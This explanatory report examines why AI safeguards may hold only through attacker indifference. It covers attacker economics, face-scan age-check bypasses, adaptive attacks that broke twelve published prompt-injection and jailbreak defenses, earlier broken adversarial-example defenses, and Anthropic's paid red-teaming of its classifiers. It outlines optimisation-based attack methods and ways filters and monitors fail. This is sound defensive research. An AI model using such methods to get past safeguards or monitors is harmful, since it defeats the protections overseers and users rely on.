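# AI safeguards that hold only because nobody has tried to break them

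## Why weak safeguards can go unbroken

Companies that build or deploy AI systems use safeguards to prevent or reveal misuse, such as filters that block certain requests, monitors that watch how people use the system, watermarks in machine-made text or pictures, rules, and limits on access. A safeguard may have no known failures because it resists attack, or because nobody able to break it has found it worth the trouble. These two cases look the same from outside, and the difference tends to emerge only when circumstances change and people seriously try to break the safeguard. Researchers who study the economics of computer crime have described the same pattern in ordinary software for well over a decade.

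On 25 July 2025, websites in the United Kingdom became legally required to check the age of people seeking adult content. The chat platform Discord complied by using a service from k-ID, which let users show an identity document or have software estimate their age from a live image of their face. Gizmodo reported that a user named Dany Sterkhov announced that same day that he had passed the check with the face of a video-game character. PC Gamer's *Brits can get around Discord's age verification* describes repeating the trick in about thirty seconds. The service asked for facial movement, which appears to stop still pictures, but game characters can move their faces too.

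Earlier tests of age-estimation software had measured how well it judged people who were not trying to fool it. In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024) ran six commercial prototypes on about eleven million archived photographs for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. On one set of visa photographs, the best average error had fallen from 4.3 years in 2014 to 3.1. The researchers excluded live sessions in front of a camera, and they stated that they had not measured the effect of disguises, cosmetics or other attempts to deceive. Their figures therefore could not show how the software would perform when people tried to fool it.

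### Indifference, robustness, friction and secrecy

Attacker indifference means that the people who could break a safeguard don't have enough reason to try. For example, few of Discord's users had any reason to learn how to fool a face scan before the British law took effect. A robust safeguard, by contrast, keeps working against a capable attacker who knows how it works and has reason to break it. Indifference depends on people's motives rather than on the safeguard, so it can disappear even if the safeguard doesn't change.

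Friction is protection that makes an attack slow or tedious but not impossible. The request for facial movement was friction. Patience alone does not overcome a hard barrier, because the attacker lacks something necessary, such as a secret key or a permission. Friction and indifference often work together, since a small nuisance is enough to turn away people who hardly cared about getting through, and this makes it easy to overestimate the protection.

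Security through secrecy means hiding how a system works in the hope that attackers will not know where to begin. It can fail without anyone attacking the safeguard itself. Gioino (2026) reported in Fortune that researchers had found nearly 2,500 files from Persona, another identity-checking company that Discord had used, publicly accessible online. The files showed, among other things, that Persona compared faces with watchlists. Any protection that depended on outsiders not knowing such details was lost. Protection that comes from attackers' indifference can survive this kind of exposure, because even a widely known weakness can go unused if nobody gains by using it.

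A classifier is a model that sorts inputs or outputs into allowed and forbidden. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give help it was built to refuse. Red-teaming means authorised attempts to break a system to find its weaknesses. It may use a static test, which tries a fixed list of attacks collected beforehand, or adaptive attacks, which someone designs or adjusts for the particular safeguard. The American age evaluation was static in the sense that its photographs were fixed in advance, but it included no attacks. Sterkhov's trick was mildly adaptive because it supplied the movement that the check required.

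### The attacker's sum

An attack pays when the chance of success times the value of success exceeds the cost of the attack plus the expected penalty:

p × V > C + L

Here p is the chance of success, V is the value of success to the attacker, C is the money and time the attack takes, and L is the expected penalty, which is the chance of detection multiplied by the attacker's loss if detected.

Suppose finding a way around a filter takes $1,000 worth of an expert's time, and the bypass is worth $50 to each user. No user has reason to pay for it alone, even if it is certain to work. If 1,000 users split the cost, each pays only $1. The break-even point is 20 users, or 40 if the bypass works only half the time. The filter is equally weak no matter how many users share the cost. Sharing does not reduce the penalty each user faces, however. If each user has a one-in-ten chance of losing an account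 worth $100, the expected penalty is $10 per user, regardless of how many take part.

Similar reasoning applies to the microeconomics of ordinary cybercrime. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley (2014) holds that an attacker's average gain must exceed the cost. The average covers all attempts, including failures, and the cost includes the work of finding victims and turning access into money. He argues that cost is the main constraint on attackers. If any attack were truly free, every target would be under attack all the time, and there would be far more spam than there is.

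In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) define the value of an attack as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the weakness and building the attack. Much of that cost is fixed. They note that breaking a program with 10,000 users is probably cheaper than breaking one with ten million, but not a thousand times cheaper. Attackers may therefore ignore obscure software even when it is badly defended.

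V need not be money, and estimates of attackers' indifference most easily go wrong by overlooking other motives. Carlini and colleagues analyse only profit but list other reasons for attacks. Curiosity motivated the Morris worm, an early program that spread itself across the internet. Hackers had political motives when they defaced the US Department of Justice's website in 1996, renaming it the "Department of Injustice". Others want status. Engadget's *Malware, Macs, and crying wolf* pointed out in 2011 that a reputation for security makes a product more attractive to people who want bragging rights. Boasting about a safeguard can therefore increase the value of breaking it. PC Gamer's reporters were all adults who could have passed the age check honestly, but they called the trick a fun hack and liked that it kept their real faces away from the company.

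Such attackers also have less work to do. Herley observes that breaking in is only the first step for a thief, while someone who wants acknowledgement needs only a few screenshots afterwards. In one case he discusses, attackers spent several hours getting into the journalist Matt Honan's Twitter and iTunes accounts, then wiped several of his devices. Herley doubts that they could have made money from what they had, so an analyst who counted only profit would have judged Honan not worth attacking.

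### Why most internet users escape harm

Most people ignore much of the standard security advice, yet most come to no harm in a given year. Weakest-link reasoning, which is common among security engineers, doesn't explain this, because it assumes that an attacker will find the easiest way in and that every way in therefore needs a defence. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) argues that someone who attacks a mass of users must make a profit on the average user, which a few easy victims do not guarantee. Knowing the name of a person's dog may occasionally open a bank account, but finding out the names of a million users' dogs would cost far more than the accounts would yield.

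The argument depends on how an attack's cost grows with the number of victims. In a scalable attack, such as spam or a self-spreading virus, doubling the number of victims adds very little to the cost. In a non-scalable or targeted attack, each victim takes separate effort, so doubling the number roughly doubles the cost. Scalable attacks reach nearly everybody, because their rewards grow in proportion to the number of victims while their costs grow more slowly. Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* quotes Herley telling an audience in 2010 that in this situation "you attack everyone as often as possible". But few types of attack can run without separate effort for each victim. Herley's paper of that year, *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, adds that targeted attackers have to look for people of unusually high and visible value, and so pass over nearly everyone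 else.

Choosing those people is hard. Suppose that one user in 10,000 is worth attacking and that the attacker needs one success in every 20 attempts to cover his costs. Herley shows that the attacker then needs an observable sign that is 500 times more common among the worthwhile targets than among everyone else. A population of a million contains 100 worthwhile targets. Even an attacker who recognised all of them could attack only 1,900 other people by mistake and still cover his costs, so he would have to rule out more than 99.8 percent of the others correctly. Herley compares this with mammography, which after decades of refinement gives a positive result about 14.5 times as often in women who have cancer as in women who do not. He concludes that most assets escape because they are not targeted, rather than because they are impregnable.

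Later evidence fits the emphasis on cost. Allodi and Massacci modelled attackers who face a large initial outlay for each new exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw). The model predicted that mass attackers would mostly use one flaw per version of a program, prefer simple flaws and be slow to adopt new ones. Records of attacks on a large collection of systems matched these predictions.

How far this reassurance applies to AI depends on what the safeguard protects. Florêncio and Herley explain why one person in a crowd of separate targets is usually safe, but a chatbot's filter is a single target that every user can attack. If one user finds a jailbreak that others can copy, reusing it takes almost no effort, so the attack is scalable from the start. Such a filter is protected by the effort needed to find the jailbreak and by the shortage of people who want what it blocks.

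### A forecast of when indifference would end

For years Apple's Mac computers suffered very little malware, and many owners credited better engineering. O'Donnell (2008), then at the security company Cloudmark, proposed a game theory model to predict when attackers would start targeting Macs.

He assumed that every Windows computer runs antivirus software, which catches a share d of new malware, and that no Mac runs any. Let f be the Windows share of all computers and v the value of one infected machine. Malware written for Windows meets a fraction f of the world's machines and gets past the antivirus on a share 1 − d of them, so its return is proportional to (1 − d) f v. Malware written for Macs meets the remaining fraction and no antivirus. Attackers should switch when the returns are equal:

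(1 − d) f v = (1 − f) v

The value v cancels out. Solving for f gives 1 / (2 − d), and the Mac share at the tipping point is what remains, (1 − d) / (2 − d). O'Donnell took d to be 80 percent, which puts the threshold at one sixth of the market. The result is very sensitive to that choice:

| Share of malware that Windows antivirus catches | Mac share at which attackers switch |
|---|---|
| 80% | 16.7% |
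| 90% | 9.1% |
| 93% | 6.5% |
| 99.7% | 0.3% |

A commentator at SecurityBrief UK accepted the economic reasoning but doubted that game theory could justify so definite a figure.

In April 2012, a malicious program called Flashback infected around 700,000 Macs. Rik Farrow, writing in ;login: (2012), the magazine of the computing association USENIX, put the Mac share at about 11 percent and noted that by O'Donnell's figure Mac users should have been safe for a while longer. Estimates of that share vary by source. Scientific American's *Big Mac Attack* gave roughly 7 percent for the world and more than 10 percent for the United States, while a count of website visits that Engadget had cited a year earlier gave between 11.7 and 17.6 percent for several rich countries.

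O'Donnell explained that antivirus software had improved more than he expected. In a Forbes article that MacSurfer carries, Andy Greenberg reran the equation with a recent test in which the weakest product caught about 93 percent of samples, and got a threshold of 6.5 percent. But Greenberg remarked that Macs had passed 6.5 percent years before, so the outbreak came later than the revised model predicted, whereas it had come earlier than the original predicted. The best product in the same test caught 99.7 percent, and at that rate Macs should have been a prime target almost from the beginning. The test also used a fixed set of 300,000 samples, whereas O'Donnell's d refers to new variants, which antivirus software presumably catches less often.

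The most likely reason for the delay is that attackers have to learn a new system before they can attack it, a factor that O'Donnell acknowledged the equation leaves out. Stefan Savage, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, told Scientific American that choosing a platform means investing in skills and software, and that Windows malware had a trade around it, with its own tools and markets. Antti Tikkanen of the security company F-Secure said there was no real market for Mac malware, so attackers had to build their own tools.

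The model also leaves out how hard it is to collect the money. According to MacRumors' *Security Firm Symantec Analyzes the Profitability of the OSX.Flashback Botnet* (2012), the malware showed more than ten million advertisements in three weeks and earned $14,000, which the attackers apparently never managed to collect. The advertising component was running on only about 10,000 of the more than 600,000 infected machines. The model has no term for the penalty either. Flashback's code contained functions that could have been used for bank fraud, but in Securelist's *OS X Mass Exploitation*, the security company Kaspersky reasoned that laundering stolen money would have required accomplices and drawn the attention of the authorities. Flashback shows that somebody thought Macs were worth attacking in 2012, but not that they were right.

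Attackers did not make a general switch to Macs afterwards either. Two years later, WeLiveSecurity (2014) described a steady trickle of ordinary Mac malware, with most of the growth in attacks on chosen victims. O'Donnell's model ignores such attacks because it treats every computer as equally valuable. According to MacRumors (2020), the antivirus company Malwarebytes found that threats detected per Mac overtook those per Windows machine in 2019. Those figures cover only Malwarebytes' customers, some of whom install the product because their computer already has a problem.

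O'Donnell was wrong about the date and expected a sudden switch when the change turned out to be gradual, but he was right on the main point. Macs had been full of flaws that attackers could use, as the "Month of Apple Bugs", a public campaign to expose them, had shown in 2007. Macs saw few attacks for years more because of attackers' calculations about what was worth attacking than because of Apple's defences. His equation also implied, less obviously, that better protection on Windows could end the Mac's immunity without any change to the Mac, and that idea held up well.

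### Four changes that end indifference

A successful attack can become more valuable when more people depend on what the safeguard protects, as happened with Macs, or when a market appears for what an attacker can take. Selinger (2026), in *Test*, a report from the German laboratory AV-TEST, attributes the recent increase in data-stealing programs for Macs to the trade in stolen data on illicit platforms. An attack on an AI system can also become more valuable when the developer keeps the same filter but introduces a new model that can do something the old one could not.

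The cost of attacking can fall. Flashback's creators did not need to discover a flaw themselves. Oracle repaired the Java flaw they used on 15 February 2012, and a published repair helps attackers work out what was wrong. By Kaspersky's chronology, the first attacks followed on 10 March, and Apple did not issue its own repair until 3 April. Carlini and colleagues expect language models to lower costs much more widely by making it affordable to search the obscure programs that human attackers skip.

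A shared tool lets many people benefit from one person's work. In 2011, Computerwoche reported, the first kit for building Mac malware went on sale. A tool can also be just a piece of information. A British article described in 1992 how to open a common type of bicycle lock with a ballpoint pen, and BikeBiz wrote that thieves had known the method since the early 1990s. The lock was equally weak for the next twelve years, but the manufacturer Kryptonite faced no crisis until September 2004, when a thread on a cycling forum discussed the method and, as CNN/Money's *Kryptonite scrambles to find solution* (2004) reported, a video of it appeared online. The company later put the cost at about ten million dollars, BikeBiz reported.

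A new motive can bring in attackers whom nobody had included in their estimates. The British law gave millions of adults a reason to get around face-based age checks by putting the checks in front of things they were used to seeing. In February 2026 Discord announced that it would apply teenagers' settings by default worldwide, which meant more users might have to prove their age, and many objected. Within days, according to 404 Media's *Free Tool Says it Can Bypass Discord's Age Verification Check*, somebody released a free program and claimed it let anyone pass the face scan with a computer-generated man.

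## Twelve published defenses retested by attackers who studied them

Researchers have published many defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants text in material an AI system reads, such as an email, so that the system treats the text as an instruction. A paper on a defense usually reports an attack success rate, the share of attacks that get past the defense, which is often close to zero. Until someone else attacks the defense, the only evidence for that rate is a test the inventors chose.

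Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked twelve of these defenses with methods they adapted to each one. Most of the defenses were published with attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the twelve. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, and the paper appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2026.

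### What the defenses do

Three of the defenses change the text the model receives. Spotlighting marks the trusted parts and tells the model to give them particular attention. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside material, so that the model does not lose track of it. RPO adds a passage that an optimisation program has found to make the model refuse harmful requests.

Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign retrain the model on examples of attacks, in the hope that it will also resist new ones. Circuit Breakers mainly targets jailbreaks, while StruQ and MetaSecAlign mainly target prompt injection. Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are filters that run separately from the model.

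Data Sentinel and MELON rely on something the attacker is not supposed to know. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the suspicious text. If the model doesn't repeat the word, the text has presumably diverted it. MELON runs the system a second time with a harmless request for a summary instead of the user's request. If the system takes the same action in both runs, the instruction for it probably came from the outside material rather than the user.

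### How the attackers worked

All the attacks followed the same loop. The attacker proposes candidate texts, scores them by how the defended system responds, selects the most promising, and uses those to update the next round. Nasr and colleagues ran the loop in four ways and chose the one they expected to work best against each defense.

The oldest of the four methods uses gradients, which measure how small changes to the text would push the model towards a forbidden answer. It requires access to the model's internals, and the team found it unreliable and used it only on RPO. In the reinforcement-learning method, an attacking model made five attempts per session and saw the system's reply and a score after each. The team gave it the methods section of the defense's paper and retrained it on the outcomes of many sessions. In the search method, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote earlier attempts eight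 at a time, another model graded the results from 1 to 10, and a program kept a varied set of the best ones. In the fourth method, people attacked the defenses themselves.

### What happened to each defense

The reinforcement learning attack beat RPO 98 percent of the time and beat Circuit Breakers and StruQ in every case the team tried. Despite Data Sentinel, the attacker could switch the model to a different task, which the model then did about as accurately as it would have with no defense. MetaSecAlign had reported a 2 percent attack success rate on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI assistant uses tools such as email and calendars. The search attack raised that rate to 96 percent.

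The team also used AgentDojo to compare several defenses on the same models. The fixed attack in the table is a standard text that comes with the benchmark.

| Defense | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Fixed attack succeeds, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search attack succeeds, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search attack succeeds, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
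| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |

The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no defense, while the search attack succeeded in 75 percent of cases. Any new defense tested on that model with the fixed attack would have received a perfect score, even if it did nothing.

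PIGuard was the most resistant of the filters, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks Gemini completed from 74 percent to 39 percent. Nasr and colleagues doubt that its advantage would last if someone tuned it to raise fewer false alarms. GPT-5 Mini's lower rates are the best result in the table for now. They believe a larger budget would overcome it too, but did not test this. MELON's secret mattered less than its inventors had assumed. On another model, Llama 3.3 70B, the search attack succeeded 76 percent of the time without knowledge that MELON existed, and 95 percent of the time when the attacker had a full description of it.

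More than 500 people took part in the human version, an online competition with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes, including $8,000 for the winner. Competitors had to write text that would make an AI agent do something its user had not asked for. The organisers disguised the models' names and did not tell competitors that a defense might be present. Shorter texts scored more points, so competitors had a reason to keep improving attacks that already worked.

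Competitors beat every challenge, although most individual submissions failed. With MELON in place, at most 2.4 percent of submissions succeeded against any model. Such a low rate gives little protection, since others can copy a single successful attack. On the 29 scenarios that both humans and the search program attempted, the humans collectively succeeded in all of them and the program in 69 percent. This comparison favours the humans, since it sets everyone who tried against a single run of the program. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75 percent and the other two did worse than the program.

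### Why fixed lists of attacks give low rates

Researchers often test a defense on published attacks that worked on older models. Some also train the defense on similar attacks, so the test mostly measures whether it recognises attacks like those it was trained on. Nasr and colleagues found that defenses with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break with new attacks.

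Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, measured how much attackers gain by learning during a test. They wrote 21 scenarios in which an AI model performs a task and an attacker controls some of the material it reads. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and defender, in 945 contests of up to 15 rounds. The attacker remembered earlier rounds, but the defender did not. In the first round, the attack success rate was 0 percent against Claude and GPT-5.4 and 1 percent against Gemini. Within 15 rounds it reached 7.9, 9.5 and 16.8 percent respectively, and it was still rising when the contests ended.

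In a separate comparison on three scenarios, attackers who could see their earlier attempts won 13 of 36 contests, while attackers who could not won none. Both had 15 tries, so more attempts alone do not explain the increase. In another set of contests, letting the defending model see the earlier rounds too cut the attack success rate from 57 to 31 percent. That protection depends on the attacker staying in the same conversation, and many services let users open a new one.

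The researchers also saved the attacks from 62 successful contests and replayed them. The attacks worked again in 67 percent of trials against the model they had originally beaten, but in only 12 percent against the other two. A list of attacks collected on one model may therefore have a low success rate on another only because the attacks were developed against a different model.

The choice of scenarios can also make a partial defense look complete. Jain and colleagues added a paragraph that told the defender to trust its original task over later additions. In two scenarios that involved forged authority, successful attacks fell from 23 in 90 contests to none. In a scenario about keeping a password secret, attacks succeeded in 18 of 45 contests both with and without the paragraph.

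Most combinations of models and scenarios in the main experiment had only five contests, so the benchmark is a poor guide to which model is safest. The attacking models also refused some strategies that a human might have used, so the rates may be too low.

### Weak optimisers and generous grading

Some inventors do test their defense with an automated attack, but they tend to use a general-purpose one without adapting it. The best known, GCG, searches for a string of characters that makes a model comply. In its original form, it takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to produce a string of about 20 word fragments. Evaluators are tempted to stop such a long search early, and the resulting string is often gibberish that a simple filter can catch.

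Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, showed that attacks can succeed much more often when the optimiser is aimed at the defense. They tested eight defenses. Three tried to detect planted instructions, four changed the model's input (by adding a warning, marking off outside text, repeating the user's request or paraphrasing the outside text), and one retrained the model. On an agent built on Llama 3 8B, ordinary GCG strings got past the paraphrasing defense 8 percent of the time. Strings designed to work after paraphrasing got past it 54 percent of the time.

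Zhan and colleagues' adapted attacks succeeded more than 50 percent of the time against every defense. Without a defense, plain planted instructions worked 56 percent of the time on the weaker of the two agents and 9 percent of the time on the Llama agent. A classifier that had flagged 61 percent of the plain attacks flagged 1 percent of the adapted ones on the weaker agent and 10 percent on the Llama agent. Both models were small even for 2025, there were only 100 test cases, and the attackers had full access to the models and defenses. They attacked each defense separately and suggested that combinations might be stronger. When Nasr and colleagues combined several filters, their attacks still got through.

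A third problem is that inventors usually evaluate their own defenses. They know better than anyone where a defense might be weak, but a successful attack would spoil their paper. Even honest inventors can easily stop looking after a few attacks fail. Data Sentinel's inventors did try some attacks designed for their defense, and reported that it missed almost none of them.

The grading may also overstate how well a defense works. Researchers often use a language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. Rando, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that a defense with a filter similar to this judge can get an almost perfect score, because it blocks the answers the judge would have counted against it. If the filter and the judge are the same model, no attack can register as a success.

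### The same pattern in image classifiers

Much of this happened earlier with image classifiers. An adversarial example is a picture altered so slightly that people hardly notice, but in a way that makes a classifier mislabel it. The usual way to make one is to follow the gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to increase the classifier's error.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. The developers of all nine claimed that their defenses held against attackers with full access. Seven worked by making the gradient useless, for instance by adding random changes or a step that cannot be differentiated. The classifiers still made mistakes, but the usual method no longer found them. The researchers replaced that step with a smooth approximation, or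 averaged over the randomness, and broke six of the seven completely and one partly. The developers of one defense had dismissed a stronger attack as computationally "impossible". When Athalye and colleagues carried out an attack of that kind, the classifier's accuracy fell from 32.8 percent to zero.

The two remaining defenses worked as claimed. Both used adversarial training, which trains the classifier on adversarial examples. The stronger one generated fresh examples against the classifier throughout training and still labelled 47 percent of pictures correctly under attack. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), this method still holds up in tests, but it takes a lot of computation with larger models, reduces accuracy on ordinary pictures and protects poorly against kinds of change that were not used in training.

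The share of defenses tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020, according to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020). Sharing code also became more common. Yet Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen recent defenses they examined, and the inventors had already run adaptive tests on almost all of them. A common mistake was to reuse an attack adapted to an earlier defense. The necessary tools already existed, and they called the fault "methodological rather than technical". The inventors of twelve defenses acknowledged that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth did not reply.

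Not everyone adopted the better standards. In *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, Carlini (2024) described a defense accepted at a top security conference. Its inventors claimed over 60 percent accuracy on handwritten digits when an attacker could shift every pixel by half its range. Such an attacker can turn every picture into the same plain grey square, so no classifier can do better than guessing among the ten digits, which gives 10 percent accuracy. Carlini broke the defense by changing one line of the inventors' test code. The inventors revised the defense twice, and another one-line change broke each revision.

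Carlini had, by his own count, broken more than 30 published defenses. He estimated that hundreds or even thousands of people could do the same, and was surprised that so few tried. He offered to buy dinner for the next person who broke a defense before he did. This is attacker indifference among researchers, since breaking a demonstration classifier brings no money and only modest credit.

### Access and computing power

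One objection to these studies is that real attackers seldom have the same advantages as the attackers in them. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large amounts of computing power, descriptions of the defenses and, for the filters, the confidence score behind each decision. An ordinary chatbot user has none of these.

They reply that they wanted to know whether each defense works, not how much effort it takes to break. Security researchers have assumed since the nineteenth century that the attacker knows the design. A defense may legitimately depend on the amount of computation needed to break it, as encryption does, but only if that amount is more than any existing technology can supply. A defense that can be broken in a day on a cluster of rented processors does not meet that standard. Athalye and colleagues had similarly argued that a defense is no more robust because an attack on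 it takes ten seconds instead of one.

This is a good answer to the question of robustness. It does not show that such defenses are useless against people who make little effort, and Nasr and colleagues accept that filters can stop unsophisticated or opportunistic attackers. But their figures suggest that the defenses slow attackers only slightly. In the AgentDojo tests, successful search attacks needed a median of 13 to 110 queries, depending on the defense and the model. The human competitors had neither confidence scores nor a description of the defense.

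Later tests found smaller effects with other attackers. In *AutoDojo* (2026), adaptive testing raised the attack success rate against PIGuard from zero to 28 percent on GPT-4o mini, but only to 4.6 percent on Gemini 2.5 Flash. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports attack success rates of up to 50 percent on a small model against PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign, all of which had done well against fixed attacks.

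The attacker's skill seems to account for much of the variation. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) reported that attacks carried over from a large human competition now succeed less than 1 percent of the time on recent Gemini models. They then had teams of AI agents search for new attacks and share notes, and the new attacks still succeeded. Every model tested was less resistant to more capable attacking agents. The agents only had to trigger an irrelevant action, not necessarily a harmful one, and the researchers had switched off the protections that surround Gemini in Google's products. A low attack success rate can therefore go out of date as better attackers become available.

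Some protections did better because they do not depend on a model recognising an attack. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes more than 20,000 adaptive attacks on nine setups for keeping secrets. Every setup that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The one that held used ordinary program code to check each reply before the user saw it. It let nothing through in 15,000 attacks, though that does not rule out a rare failure. Nasr and colleagues left out defenses that fix an agent's plan before it reads any outside material, because attacks on them could not succeed in most of the scenarios they tested. Such defenses suit fewer tasks because they limit what the agent can do.

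## Misuse classifiers that were attacked for pay

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, paid outsiders to attack one of its own safeguards and published how far they got. The safeguard is a set of classifiers that screen users' questions and Claude's answers to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The classifiers mainly target universal jailbreaks, which work on most of the dangerous requests in a field. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) argue that these matter most because making a weapon takes many steps. An untrained person would need detailed help with nearly all of them and couldn't tell a correct answer from a wrong one, so a jailbreak that works only occasionally would be of little use.

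### How the classifiers work

The researchers began with a written list of rules, which they call a constitution, describing both permitted and forbidden content. On chemical weapons, for example, the rules forbid help with acquiring restricted chemicals but permit explanations of high-school chemistry. Without the rules permitting content, the classifiers would refuse far more harmless questions.

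A language model without the usual training to refuse then wrote large numbers of questions and answers to fit the rules. The researchers used software to translate these examples, paraphrase them, and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also had a model invent new attacks, and they added harmless queries from contractors. They trained one classifier on users' inputs and another on Claude's outputs. If a new danger appears, Anthropic can change the rules and generate new examples.

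Claude displays an answer while it is still producing it, so a check at the end would come too late. The output classifier makes a new estimate after each token, which is a word or part of a word. It estimates

p(y = 1 | t₁, …, tₖ)

where t₁ to tₖ are the tokens so far and y = 1 means that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the answer stops there. Early in training, the researchers scored each estimate separately. They gradually switched to scoring the highest estimate so far, because in use a single false alarm is enough to cut off a harmless answer.

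A lower threshold catches more attacks but also stops more innocent users. The researchers made the first prototype very strict, and it refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic on Claude's website. For a later version, they expanded the list of permitted content and used a smaller model. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, this version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. It added 23.7 percent to the cost of running Claude. Users with chemistry questions noticed the refusals more than others.

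### The private bounty and the public challenge

A bug bounty is an offer of money for reporting a working attack. Anthropic ran its first one on the strict prototype through HackerOne, a company that organises such programmes. About 800 people applied, Anthropic invited 405, and 183 actively took part over two months. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report for a single jailbreak that got answers to ten forbidden questions. An answer passed if it scored at least half as many points for detail as answers from a model without safeguards. Participants received a description of the system and, for most of the programme, could revise a report once after learning which answers had passed.

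Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. The researchers based the estimate on usage logs but calibrated it with the participants' own reports of their hours, which may have inflated it.

None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, and nine contained answers to more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report had answers to more than five, and the best participant had six across all reports combined. Anthropic paid out $95,000. One report appeared to contain a universal jailbreak because a programming error let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had triggered.

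The result is impressive, but it applies to a filter too strict for any company to use. Participants also got paid once an answer contained half the full detail, so they had little reason to improve an attack further. But the best reports may look more dangerous than they were. In most of them, participants exploited the grading, for instance with very long answers that earned points for tangential technical detail.

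Sharma and colleagues also estimated how much partial success would help an attacker. They took the best participant's six out of ten as a 60 percent chance of getting a detailed answer at each step of a weapons project. If the project required ten detailed answers, the chance of getting them all would be 0.6 to the tenth power, or 0.6 percent. They call the model illustrative because it treats the steps as independent and equally difficult.

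In an automated test with 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts, the more practical version of the classifiers cut the success rate from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. Anthropic then invited the public to attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with classifiers in place, from 3 to 10 February 2025. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper, reports the results. Participants had to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons, one after another, and a program graded each attempt immediately. On the third day Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

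The 339 participants spent roughly 3,700 hours and sent more than 300,000 messages. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two. One of them, the team of Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova, had a universal jailbreak. Another entrant's jailbreak was borderline universal, because he had to change it for some questions and supply parts of one answer himself. The other two used several separate jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Anthropic paid the four entrants $55,000 altogether, more than it had promised.

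| | Private bounty | Public challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Active participants | 183 | 339 |
| Estimated hours | 4,720 | 3,700 |
| Duration | Two months | One week |
| Forbidden questions | 10 | 8 |
| Top prize | $15,000 | $20,000 |
| Total paid | $95,000 | $55,000 |
| Universal jailbreaks | 0 | 1, plus 1 borderline |

Anthropic points out that the challenge was in some ways easier than a real attack. A real attacker has no program to grade the answers he gets, so he would have to follow the instructions to find out whether they work. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged during the week of the challenge, but in a real attack it would fix weaknesses as it found them and investigate users who repeatedly set off the classifiers. These are fair points, but a real attacker would have more than a week and might be far more motivated than someone trying to win $20,000.

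### A cheaper design, attacked again

Anthropic kept paying for attacks, and people found more universal jailbreaks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers sent 695,000 queries to a system with the original design. They found 13 serious jailbreaks, meaning ones that got the system to answer more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions, and the people who found those four reported spending an average of 27 hours on each.

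The original design used one classifier for the question and another for the answer, so a harmful exchange could get through if each half looked harmless by itself. The researchers replaced the pair with a single "exchange classifier" that checks the answer together with the question. This made attacks harder but increased the computation by half, so they next put a smaller classifier in front of it, which passed on only suspicious exchanges.

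In the final design, the first check is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the numbers inside Claude as it produces each token. Claude already computes those numbers, so the probe adds almost no computation. The probe sends about 5.5 percent of traffic to a full classifier, and the system then combines the two scores, weighting the probe 0.55 and the classifier 0.45.

| Design | Computing cost (original = 100) | Ordinary requests refused | Attackers' queries | Serious jailbreaks | Universal jailbreaks in the bounty |
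|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
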